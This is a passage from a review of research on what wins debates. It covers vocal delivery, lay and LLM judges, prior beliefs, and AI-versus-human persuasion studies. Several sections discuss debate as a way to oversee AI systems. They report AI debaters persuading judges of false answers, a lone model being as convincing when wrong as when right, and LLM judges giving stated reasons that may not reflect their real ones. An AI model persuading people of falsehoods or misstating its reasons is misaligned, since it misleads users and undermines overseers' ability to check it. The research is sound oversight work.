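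Nguyen and colleagues used software to measure voice, so knowledge of the result could not affect the measurements. Measures of loudness were the best predictors, and pitch mattered less. The researchers suggest that varying loudness makes a speaker more persuasive.

Loudness in a recording also depends on the microphone, the room and the distance between the speaker and the microphone. The speeches came from YouTube videos made under widely varying conditions, which the researchers list as a limitation. If better-equipped tournaments or later rounds also had better speakers, loudness would predict scores even if the judges didn't care about it. All eight speakers in a debate also share the same room and panel. If speeches from one debate appeared in both the data used to fit the model and the data used to test it, the model could partly predict scores from the sound that recordings of the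 same debate share. Either problem would make the 18% figure too high.

The voice measurements explained 18% of the variation in men's scores but only 6% in women's. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that judges may apply different standards to men's and women's voices. The figure for women varied so much between test samples that the true value could be much higher or close to zero.

### Changing the delivery and nothing else

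None of these associations shows that a debater would win more often by sounding better. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning each judge to one of two versions of a debate. This would work better for delivery than for formal language, because they can edit fillers and long pauses out of a recorded speech without changing its arguments. In a simpler test, some judges would watch a debate and others would read the transcript, which would measure the combined effect of voice and gesture.

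Such experiments need many judges. Suppose that a debater has a 50% chance of winning the original debate and that editing raises it to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 385 judges for each version. If editing raised the chance only to 55%, they would need about 1,560. Small effects are plausible, since most choices about how to design a persuasive message make little difference. Researchers would also need to test several debates, because removing hesitations could matter more for a nervous speaker than for a fluent one.

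When researchers rewrite a speech to make it clearer or more formal, people who know the subject could first compare the two versions and reject any pair in which the argument had changed.

### Lay and trained judges

DebateUS's *What do lay judges vote on?* tested whether untrained judges vote for the better speaker, as debaters often assume. It used 45 ballots from a New York school tournament on whether South Korea should deploy missile defences. Most of the judges were volunteers with little or no experience of debate. The author expected most of them to vote on speaking ability, and sorted the ballots by the main reason each judge gave.

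| Main reason on the ballot | Ballots |
|---|---|
| Whether missile defence was in South Korea's interest | 23 |
| Public speaking, such as confidence and eye contact | 12 |
| General skill in argument, such as strong evidence and good reasoning | 10 |

By this count, 33 of the 45 judges decided on substance. One wrote that the side against the motion was the best organised, but voted for the other side because it had made an important argument that went unanswered.

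This is weak evidence about lay judges in general. Even if the ballots were independent, the share of judges who decided on speaking could be anywhere from 16% to 41%, and they weren't fully independent because some judges filled in several. The person who sorted the ballots works with the league that ran the tournament, and nobody repeated the sorting. The organisers had told the judges to decide on the arguments and to reward good speaking with speaker points, so judges without this instruction might have voted differently.

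The judges who wrote the 12 ballots about speaking seem to have ignored the instruction. But comments on a ballot are also advice to students. At least one of these ballots contained only comments on the speaking and no reason for the decision. That judge may have voted on the arguments and thought the students needed more help with their delivery.

DebateUS had no ballots from trained judges to compare with. The lay and expert panels at the HWS Round Robin agreed fairly well, but the teams there were so good that presumably all of them spoke fluently. As with the ties on DebateArt, judges who care a lot about speaking and judges who ignore it will agree if the debaters speak equally well. A difference would be easier to see at a tournament for beginners, because some beginners have good arguments but deliver them badly.

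The judges of the speeches that Nguyen and colleagues studied were trained, and many were accomplished debaters, but they still tended to give lower scores to speeches with more fillers. They may have penalised the fillers or noticed weaker arguments in the same speeches.

### The reasons that LLM judges give

In *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024) had nine LLMs debate one another on 25 topics, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels. Each pair debated every topic twice, with each model going first once. GPT-4 judged the debates and then chose the main reason for its decision from a list of six: clarity, factuality, counterarguments, persuasiveness, conciseness and coherence. It most often chose clarity and coherence.

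Human judges seem to give different reasons from GPT-4. Most of the New York volunteers wrote about the motion itself, and the workers who compared pairs of online comments most often said that the winning comment had more or better reasons. But the people could write whatever they wanted, while GPT-4 had to choose from a list that did not include "better reasons". Coherence is also partly about substance, because contradictions weaken a case. Clarity and coherence were also the first and last items on the list, so if GPT-4 tends to choose items at the ends of a list, it would have named them more often whatever the debates were like.

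Three students also judged 50 debates between two versions of Llama 2, and picked the same winner as GPT-4 in 43, 41 and 38 of them. The students may still have had different reasons than GPT-4, since a debater with better arguments may also be clearer.

A stated reason can also be wrong. On 18 of the 25 topics that these two Llama models debated, neither model won both debates, so swapping their roles often changed the result. This may be because one side of the topic was easier to defend or because GPT-4 favoured a position in the speaking order, but the list of reasons included neither explanation.

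Such a preference can be strong. When Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 22 four-team tournament debates three times each, it picked the team that spoke last in 56 of the 66 trials. Based on the real results, it should have picked that team about 10 times. If GPT-4 had explained these choices by praising the team's clarity, the explanation would have been misleading.

The wording of the question can also affect an LLM judge's verdict. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 picked the same winner as the voters in 82% of 1,500 Debate.org debates. When they asked it to name the loser instead, it agreed with the voters only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. GPT-4's agreement varied much less, at 81% for the loser and 84% for the winner with the same labels. Two of the researchers also judged 75 debates each, and agreed with the voters 77% and 79% of the time. GPT-4's verdicts are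 therefore about as close to the voters' as one person's are, but this does not show that it reaches them in the same way. The voters could award points for spelling, grammar and conduct, so an LLM judge that favoured good prose could match them partly for that reason.

Judging the arguments separately from everything else may be particularly hard for an LLM. Debatrix's error in matching the overall results on DebateArt was about 42, on the scale used earlier. When it judged only the arguments, its error in matching the voters' choices on arguments was 47.5. It may have been responding to other qualities despite instructions to consider only the arguments. The overall judgment also combined three separate analyses, which could have made it more accurate by averaging out mistakes.

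*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) tested LLM judges on single long speeches for or against a topic. The larger models' scores were often close to those of human raters, though the models were harsher, especially on poor speeches. The LLM judges also scored machine-written speeches that human raters had not. The researchers acknowledge that a bias towards certain styles may have raised some of those scores, and that people might have scored the speeches differently. Each speech got a single score that combined relevance, style, factual accuracy and argument strength, so the scores do not isolate the effect of style.

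## Judges' prior beliefs and the truth of the case

A judge may have prior opinions on the topic or know one of the debaters, and either can influence her verdict regardless of how well the two sides argue. One side may also be right, which should help it if judges respond to substance, because a debater who defends the truth has more real evidence to use.

### Voters who share a debater's religion

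Members of Debate.org could list their religion, their politics and their positions on controversial issues such as abortion and the death penalty. Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, used these profiles to test whether voters' beliefs or debaters' language better predicted who persuaded whom. Members' religion and politics were linked to their positions on the issues. A program given only those positions could tell conservatives from liberals 92% of the time and atheists from Christians 83% of the time.

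In the test on religion, the two debaters had different religious views, for example a Christian and an atheist. The researchers kept only voters who shared one debater's view and changed their stance during the debate. They then predicted which debater had won each voter over, so this test measures changes in stance rather than verdicts. The table gives the results for debates about religion.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
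|---|---|
| None (always picking the side that convinced more voters) | 56.1% |
| Debaters' personal pronouns | 57.0% |
| Positive and negative associations of debaters' words | 61.3% |
| Pronouns and word associations | 65.4% |
| Which debater shared the voter's religion | 65.4% |
| Shared religion and word associations | 66.4% |

Each voter shared a religious view with exactly one debater. A success rate of 65% therefore means that about two in three of these voters moved towards the debater who shared their view, and the rest moved towards the other. But the test leaves out voters whose stance stayed the same. Prior beliefs may have affected those voters most, since a firm believer might keep her stance whatever she reads.

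Durmus and Cardie ran this test and a similar one on politics, predicting which debater would get more of a voter's points. They conclude that prior beliefs matter more than language. In the debates about religion, however, beliefs and language predicted the result equally well. The comparison also favors beliefs, because the program used the religion given in a voter's profile but measured the arguments only by word counts, which cannot show whether a reason is any good. A better measure of the arguments might have predicted the results better.

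Combining religion with language added only one point, but they may still measure different things. Two unrelated yes-or-no clues that are each right 65% of the time are still right only 65% of the time together, because when they disagree there is no reason to trust one over the other.

The language features that helped predict votes changed once the program also used the voter's religion. Pronouns, for example, did not improve predictions that already used religion. Some language features may therefore seem to persuade people only because of who happened to be voting.

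The effect of shared religion could come from loyalty or from the arguments themselves. A Christian judge may find an argument from scripture strong because she accepts its premise, and an atheist may reject it because he doesn't, but both are judging the argument's substance. The same two explanations could account for Youk and colleagues' finding that judges preferred arguments that matched their own moral values.

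Prior beliefs can also make a quality look more important than it is. Suppose a supporter of the motion votes for the For side out of loyalty and rates its arguments as more convincing because she already agrees with them. Her convincingness ratings will then predict her verdict without having caused it. Belluzzo and colleagues asked their raters for their stance before each debate, so a regression on those data could include stance as a control. Predicting her verdict from the other raters' scores would also help, unless most of them shared her opinion.

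### Social ties on the same site

Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Modeling the Factors of User Success in Online Debate*, studied which members of a debate site win over the years rather than who wins a single debate. They divided each member's time on the site into three stages and measured success only from the second stage on. They called members successful if they won at least 70% of their debates and unsuccessful if they won at most 30%. They then paired each successful member with an unsuccessful one, matched by number of debates, and tried to predict which was the successful one. In a harder version, both members of each pair had won at most 30% of their debates in the first stage.

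The table gives the published "weighted recall", which equals the share of pairs that the program got right.

| Information used | All 2,154 pairs | 957 pairs who both started badly |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the commoner answer) | 51% | 52% |
| Similarity to voters in beliefs and background | 61% | 56% |
| Who votes in whose debates | 71% | 70% |
| All social ties and activity on the site | 72% | 71% |
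| Number of words written | 70% | 65% |
| All features of the member's own language | 73% | 64% |
| Social ties, own language and response to opponents | 82% | 78% |

Durmus and Cardie's conclusion that social interactions matter most holds for the members who started badly, but among all pairs, language alone was just as good a predictor. Sharing the voters' beliefs and background was a much weaker predictor than either.

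The most useful social information was the network of votes, which links each voter to the debaters whose debates she voted in, whichever side she chose. Successful members tended to have links to other well-connected members. This pattern could come from favouritism, with regulars on the site rewarding each other with votes, but good debaters might also attract the regulars or learn from judging strong debates.

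The definition of success may also explain part of the pattern. The researchers divided a member's wins by all of her debates, including those without votes, which presumably have no winner. Suppose that Ana and Ben each take part in ten debates. Ana gets votes in all ten and wins seven, so she counts as successful. Ben gets votes in only four and wins three. He wins 75% of the debates that get votes, compared with Ana's 70%, but he counts as unsuccessful because he wins only 30% of all his debates.

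Word count has a similar problem. It predicted success almost as well as all the language features combined, but members who abandon debates halfway write less and presumably lose. Successful members also used a less varied vocabulary, whereas Youk and colleagues found more varied wording on the more convincing side. The less varied vocabulary may only reflect longer texts, because variety was measured here as the number of different words divided by the total number, which falls as a text gets longer.

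Social ties therefore predict who wins on Debate.org, but it is unclear how many votes they changed. Researchers could test this better by hiding the debaters' names from a random half of the voters.

### Matched debaters as a test of content

Most motions on Debate.org have no known right answer. To test whether being right helps a debater win, researchers need questions with known answers. They also need debaters of equal skill, because otherwise the correct side might win only because it had the better debater.

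When two copies of the same language model debate each other, they share a vocabulary and habits of style, so their clarity, confidence and formality should be about equal. A judge who responds only to presentation would then pick the true answer half the time. If judges do better than that and did not already know the answer, they must be responding to the content, such as better evidence or a contradiction that one copy exposed in the other's case.

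Most of these experiments come from research on AI safety. Debate is one proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check them, and it works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judges in these experiments usually decide which answer is true, not who debated better.

The match is also only approximate, because a model may argue less well for an answer that conflicts with what it learned in training. Carro and colleagues' earlier experiment on moral dilemmas found that models were more persuasive when arguing for positions they agreed with. A true case also doesn't cancel out the effect of rhetoric. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical changes to AI debates moved judges' choices by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side whose arguments were changed.

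### Earlier debates about stories

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues had debaters argue over two possible answers to a question about a science fiction story. The debaters could read the story and quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judges saw only the debate, and nearly all began with close to 50% confidence in each answer.

When people debated people, judges were right 84% of the time. When GPT-4 debated GPT-4, they were right in 78% of 87 debates, which is far above chance. But GPT-4 argued poorly for false answers. When a single copy advised the judge without an opponent, judges were right more often if it defended the false answer (87%) than the true one (74%). In the GPT-4 debates, judges may therefore have noticed a badly argued case rather than weighed the evidence on both sides.

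The researchers also examined the 24 wrong answers in the debates between people, and could assign more than one cause to each. In 11 cases, the debater with the true answer had left out important evidence. In 9, the judge had missed a clear argument. The researchers attributed at most 5 of the errors partly to style or rhetoric, although the influence of style on a judge was harder to spot than a missing quotation.

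Khan and colleagues (2024) ran similar debates between LLMs in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges in those debates reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led judges to the truth more often. This counts against the fear that persuasive skill mainly helps whoever is wrong, at least where judges can rely on genuine quotations.

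### Judges who began with a false belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied debates without quotations. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological facts that most people don't know. Each copy wrote three short arguments. Both wrote at the same time, and the researchers varied whose argument came first on the page, so the order should not have favoured the truth.

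Each judge first said what she believed about a general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. She then chose between two specific statements. In this example, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that the country funded research into such flights and concluded that they were not viable. After reading a debate over the two statements, she chose again.

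| Judge's general belief at the start | Judges | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 47 | 29 (61.7%) | 33 (70.2%) |
| False | 45 | 9 (20.0%) | 20 (44.4%) |
| All | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) |

The judges' initial accuracy averaged 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two statements, because the researchers made sure that about half of the judges held a false general belief and wrote the false statements to fit it. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft have never existed will reject the idea that a government banned them. The judges with false beliefs were right only 20% of the time at first, which lowered the average.

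After the debate, 39 of the 92 judges were wrong. Of these, 35 had been wrong from the start and 4 had switched away from the true statement. Another 19 judges switched from the false statement to the true one.

The rise of 16 points is statistically significant, but it exaggerates how much the truth helped. If the debates had just confused everyone and left them guessing at random, accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 50%. The 53 right answers out of 92 are not clearly better than guessing, which would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

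The switches are better evidence. Of the judges who began wrong, 35% changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who began right. If both groups had been equally likely to switch, a gap this large in favour of the truth would arise less than 1% of the time. Initial confidence doesn't explain the gap either, because the judges who began wrong were slightly more confident than those who began right.

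More judges read the same kind of debate in the study's other experiments and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Of the 127 who later talked with other people, 63% answered correctly after reading the debate, up from 52% before. Of the 105 who later exchanged arguments with two LLMs, 54% answered correctly, up from 50%. Including the original 92 judges, 190 of 324 answered correctly, or 59%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. This is clearly above chance, though not by much, and the combined group started at 48%, so guessing can't account for this result.

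Judges did no better when a single copy of Claude argued for one statement and answered their questions. Their accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Of the 80 judges, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one. Claude was evidently about as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right, as long as no opponent replied. This fits the idea that judges who cannot check facts depend on an opponent to expose a weak case.

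Carro and colleagues required each copy to stay consistent with the general belief behind its statement, which may have made the false statements easier to expose. The copy defending the false account of American policy had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, so its opponent could point out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. A debater free to choose its arguments might have admitted that Concorde flew and defended the statement another way. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them.

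LLM judges benefited less consistently from the debates. Leading commercial models given no instructions about what to believe were already right about 85% of the time or more, probably because their training data included the facts. The debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the false general belief, it chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same instruction, rose from 4% to 20%. These models may partly have been following the instruction to play a role, so the results are weak evidence of how firmly they would hold a belief of their own.

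### Mainstream and sceptical judges

The people who judged Carro and colleagues' debates had probably given little thought to mirror molecules or exascale computers. People tend to have firmer views about COVID-19, which copies of GPT-4o debated in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. Together they judged 448 debates over whether particular claims were true. The judges could question both copies, and both could cite reference sources.

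| Judges | Right before the debate | Right after it | Right after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 64.3% |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about 7 points from the debates, so sceptical views did not stop people from learning. The study's abstract gives gains of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, but these figures compare debate with a single adviser. The 15.2-point gap arose mainly because mainstream judges became less accurate after listening to one adviser, who argued for the false answer about half of the time. The 4.7-point gap could easily be due to chance.

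The two groups were almost equally accurate at the start because the claims were narrower than the beliefs that divided the groups. One true claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Someone who believes masks work might wrongly reject this claim and a sceptic might accept it, so being right about the general question does not help much. Carro and colleagues' false statements, by contrast, followed from the false general belief, so their two groups started 42 points apart.

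Even after the debates, about 30% of the answers about COVID-19 were wrong. Judges with mainstream views kept their original answer in about 76% of debates, and sceptical judges kept theirs in about 72%. In Carro and colleagues' main experiment, 75% of the 92 judges kept their original answer. A judge's original answer therefore predicts the final one about three times out of four, which is more accurate than any model of the debaters' language in public debates has been.

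That comparison slightly overstates the influence of prior beliefs. A judge may keep her answer because the debate gave her good reasons for it, and Carro and colleagues asked for the first answer only minutes before the second, so some judges may have wanted to seem consistent. Prior beliefs may also influence decisions by changing how judges rate the arguments. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 article in the journal *Cognition* by Deans-Browne and Singmann, who found that how good everyday arguments seemed to people depended more on their prior beliefs than on the arguments' quality.

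## Whether good presentation lets AI systems win debates

Better presentation helps an AI system win debates only if judges reward it, either directly or because it makes the arguments more convincing. The LLM in Belluzzo and colleagues' experiment scored higher on presentation but won only 51.2% of the verdicts. Judges may give presentation little weight, or a weakness in some other area may have offset the LLM's advantage.

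Contests that vary how much material an AI system has, while its writing stays about as polished, can help show whether it wins because of its polish or its material. If polish is the reason, the system should do about as well with less material, whereas its advantage should shrink if the material is the reason.

### Project Debater

Before LLMs could write good debate speeches, IBM built Project Debater, which assembled speeches mostly from existing text. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes how it searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence on the motion. It added general arguments that people had written or edited in advance, such as that bans create black markets. For its rebuttals, it listed claims the opponent might make, checked which ones the opponent made, and answered those.

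In February 2019, the system argued for preschool subsidies against Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world championships, in front of a live audience in San Francisco. More than half of the audience said afterwards that the system had enriched their knowledge, while about 20% said this of Natarajan, according to VentureBeat (2019). But the audience gave Natarajan the win, as Carville and Kahn (2019) reported in *IBM's AI 'Miss Debater' Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion*. Slonim, who led the research, said after the debate that the system's rhetorical skills did not yet match Natarajan's.

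Government Technology reported the opposite result for the question about knowledge. However, Slonim told Scientific American in *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that audiences favoured the system on this question in almost all of its debates. IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate* describes one of these debates, against the Israeli champion Noa Ovadia on space exploration.

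The San Francisco debate is weak evidence that a better speaker can beat a more informative one, because Project Debater had much less room to gain votes than Natarajan. Before the speeches, 79% of the audience supported the subsidies and 13% opposed them, so Project Debater could gain at most 21 percentage points, while Natarajan could gain up to 87. In two earlier debates in 2018, the system won one and almost tied the other, according to Scientific American.

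Project Debater also did slightly worse than expert debaters when people read its speeches instead of hearing them. For each of 78 motions, 15 people read opening speeches without knowing who or what had produced them. They rated the system's speeches close to the experts', but significantly lower. The system also made mistakes in content, such as bringing up livestock in a debate about artificial insemination.

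The amount of material mattered too. In a separate set of 36 motions, the speeches contained about 1,500 words in total on the best-rated motions and about 800 on the worst-rated ones. The system spoke for longer when it had found more relevant arguments, so the extra words probably reflect better material.

### GPT-4 with and without facts about its opponent

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran 600 short written debates with 900 people in the United States. They randomly assigned each participant a motion, a side and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant. Both debaters wrote an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In half the conditions, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

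Participants rated their agreement with the motion from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table compares each type of opponent with a human who had no personal data. The last column converts the odds into the share of comparisons, excluding ties, that the opponent would win.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement (95% interval) | More persuasive than an ordinary human opponent |
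|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% (+26% to +161%) | 64% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% (−16% to +77%) | 55% |
| Human with personal data | −16% (−42% to +23%) | 46% |

Only GPT-4 with personal data had a clear advantage. GPT-4's writing was easy to tell from people's. It was shorter, harder to read and, according to a program that counts types of words, more analytical, while people wrote "I" and "you" more often. But GPT-4 wrote in almost the same style with and without the personal data, so style doesn't explain why the data helped. Salvi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 used the data to choose issues that mattered to the participant, but they did not test this.

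The style may have had some effect in both versions. Without personal data, GPT-4's true share could be from about 46% to 64%, so style could have helped moderately or hurt slightly. The direct comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 was barely significant (p = 0.04). The human opponents were paid online participants, not experienced debaters.

These participants were unusual judges because they had just spent ten minutes arguing for the other side. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to move further towards their assigned side. A judge who only watches the debate has no position to defend and might respond differently.

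### World championship debaters against newer models

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against much stronger human competitors in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their June preprint, the source of the 18,978 conversations mentioned earlier, reports four experiments in which AI systems and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people. The AI persuaders varied by experiment and included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

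In the first three experiments, each participant discussed one of ten British policy questions in writing with an AI or a human persuader. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants rated their attitude on three scales from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers told the AI models to persuade people with information, because this had worked best in Hackenburg's earlier study of political persuasion.

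The AI moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 points relative to the control group in the first two experiments. World championship debaters did 6.0 points worse than the AI, even though they could choose their issues, research them in advance and win bonuses of £1,000. The third experiment tested 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The AI beat them by 5.9 points (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5).

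In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Participants who talked to the AI donated an average of 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser donated 6.6 pence more.

More confident wording doesn't seem to explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer words such as "absolutely" and "very" than people did, but it also hedged less. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for all these differences, its advantage did not shrink. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying mainly on personal skills (stories, the partner's values, or questions and listening) rather than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and the AI still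 led by 6.0 points.

### The same AI at human speed

The second experiment tested whether the AI's advantage depended on how fast and how much it wrote. Some of the elite debaters returned after training with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past conversations and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The researchers also created a limited version of the AI that waited before replying and wrote messages about as long as the debaters'.

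The models did not follow instructions about length exactly, so the researchers changed the target each day:

next target = (debaters' average − p × AI's average so far) / (1 − p)

Here, p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. For example, if the debaters averaged 51 words and the AI had averaged 60 after 40% of the conversations, the next target would be (51 − 24) / 0.6 = 45 words. The method matched average message length, though individual messages could be longer or shorter.

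| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before a reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |
| Elite debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |

The coached debaters and the limited AI were almost equally persuasive. The limited AI presumably still wrote fluent and well-organised sentences, so if polish alone made arguments much more persuasive, it should have beaten the debaters. Polish could still have a small benefit, because this comparison probably had a margin of error close to the 1.6 points in the comparison with canvassers. The limited AI also came about 2 points closer to the unrestricted AI than the uncoached debaters had in the first experiment, and better writing could be part of the reason.

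The limits cut the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. If the missing claims caused the whole fall of 4.2 points, each doubling of the number of claims would add about 2.6 points. At the earlier study's rate of 0.30 points per claim, losing 25 claims would have caused a fall of 7.5 points, so the later claims in a long conversation probably add less than the first few.

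The number of claims also predicted persuasion outside this test. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, and the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, explained 89% of the differences in their persuasiveness. After adjustment for the number of claims, human persuaders were only 0.9 points behind the AI, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so length alone probably does not explain why the AI's long messages were persuasive.

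This analysis is weaker evidence than the test of the limited AI, because the researchers did not assign the number of claims at random. A person who is interested in the conversation may keep it going, hear more claims and also be easier to persuade. The limited AI differed from the unrestricted one in reply speed and length, so the test doesn't show which mattered more. Short messages also leave less room for a clear structure, and an instant, detailed reply may impress people as a fluent speech does.

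The participants' ratings fit the information-based explanation fairly well. Limiting the AI lowered its ratings for strong arguments and for teaching participants something by about 12 points each, but lowered its ratings for enjoyment and for making participants feel understood by only 6 or 7 points. But a halo effect could have lowered all four ratings, perhaps the one for strong arguments most. In the charity experiment, participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all 14 questions about persuasive techniques, but the researchers warn that a general sense of having been convinced may have raised the scores.

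Hackenburg and colleagues also offer three reasons why the number of claims might matter. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The third reason is close to presentation, because the list impresses people who have not weighed its contents. Participants did not weigh the claims very carefully, since their suspicion that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

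The main paper reports no ratings of clarity or formality. Researchers could test the effect of polish directly by having an LLM rewrite the debaters' messages in its own style without adding claims.

### When another LLM gives the verdict

AI systems have had some of their most impressive results with LLM judges. In *Debatable Intelligence*, GPT-4.1 wrote 152 opening speeches of about 600 words, and all five LLM judges rated them above speeches by expert human debaters. Some of these judges, including Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3, came from other companies, so they were not favouring writing by their own company's model.

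When Llama explained its scores, it described GPT-4.1's speeches as the most coherent and clear. GPT-4 also mostly cited clarity and coherence when it judged the debates in Moniri and colleagues' experiment. Good presentation therefore seems to help most with LLM judges. However, the strongest LLM judges gave very low scores to speeches by older systems, so they did not simply prefer machine-written text. The human speeches were transcripts of recordings, which may read less clearly than they sounded. Because GPT-4.1 wrote single speeches that nobody answered, the scores don't show whether it would win a debate.

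Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) tested complete debates in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*. Their system, DeepDebater, uses groups of LLM agents to research, write and criticise speeches for policy debate, an American format in which debaters read out long quotations from published sources. The agents search more than 3 million pieces of evidence that students have used at tournaments.

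DeepDebater faced human-written opening cases in 20 simulated debates, and Gemini judged it the winner in 17 (85%). With so few debates, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. When Claude judged the same transcripts, the win rate was 80%. Gemini mostly praised DeepDebater's evidence and point-by-point rebuttals, although an LLM judge's stated reasons may not be the real ones. More seriously, no experienced debater answered the system's replies, because the human cases were written in advance.

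Roush and colleagues also asked five debate coaches to rate individual arguments without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the coaches gave DeepDebater's arguments an average of 4.32 for quality and the human arguments 3.65. These ratings are some evidence from people that the system builds good arguments, but each round covered only three arguments from each source, and the coaches did not judge any debates.

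*Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* is more useful because human judges and an LLM judge decided the same 30 debates between people and Agent4Debate. The table gives each side's share of the points, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Judge and criterion | Agent4Debate | Human debaters |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, language | 90% | 10% |
| LLM judge, sources | 83% | 17% |
| LLM judge, arguments | 80% | 20% |
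| LLM judge, overall | 86% | 14% |
| Human judges, overall | 59% | 41% |

The LLM judge gave Agent4Debate an overwhelming win, while the human judges gave it a lead that could be due to chance, given the small sample. The researchers think that experienced judges consider other qualities only when the debaters are nearly equal on logic and debating skill. If so, Agent4Debate's huge lead on language would have helped it in only a few debates.

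The LLM judge agreed less with the human judges when people were debating. Across debates between AI systems, its agreement with them was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding the debates with human debaters lowered this to 0.56. The human judges agreed with one another about equally in both cases (0.74 and 0.73), so the debates with human debaters were probably not much harder to judge.

Even this LLM judge's decisions did not depend on language alone. In another test, the full version of Agent4Debate debated a version that could not search for information. The two split the points for language almost evenly, 51% to 49%, but the full version took 71% of the points overall.

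### From persuading a partner to convincing a judge

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, nobody had the job of refuting the AI. An experienced opponent could attack the weakest of its 37 claims to make the judge doubt the rest, and might also expose gaps in the AI's understanding. De Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, found that LLMs conduct dialogue better than they understand it. A model could therefore sound well informed to a partner who asks few questions but do worse under cross-examination.

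However, making many claims could help even more in a debate than in a conversation. If the rules count unanswered arguments in full, an opponent who has time to refute only 10 of 37 claims concedes the other 27. Policy debaters already do this by reading their evidence extremely fast, which they call "spreading". Limits on speaking time or length reduce the advantage because both sides then have the same room for claims.

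People also wouldn't have to type in a spoken debate. The uncoached debaters wrote roughly 34 words per minute (54 words in about 95 seconds), while the tournament speakers in Nguyen and colleagues' recordings averaged 217. Hackenburg and colleagues did not let the human persuaders paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, which may have slowed them further. If the AI won because it could deliver more information, it would probably lose much of its lead against people who could speak.

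An AI with the same speaking time as a person might still have more facts ready to use. The limited AI made about 1.7 times as many claims per word as the unrestricted one, assuming their conversations contained about the same number of messages. An AI could use that ability to fit more evidence into its speaking time.

The results with human judges fit a smaller advantage for AI systems in debates than in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Agent4Debate's 59% and the 51.2% in Belluzzo and colleagues' experiment are both compatible with an even contest. But both studies used models from 2024, and the larger effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found may come partly from better models. They could check this by having independent judges evaluate transcripts of debates between the newer models and the same elite debaters.

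Written debates remove the human voice, which may be one of people's strengths. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research that found political videos only slightly more persuasive than the same kind of message in text. That research tested messages without an opponent, so it is weak evidence about live debates, where a speaker can hesitate or sound sure of a reply. AI systems can also speak. Project Debater used a synthetic voice designed for argument, and DeepDebater can deliver its speeches through an animated face.

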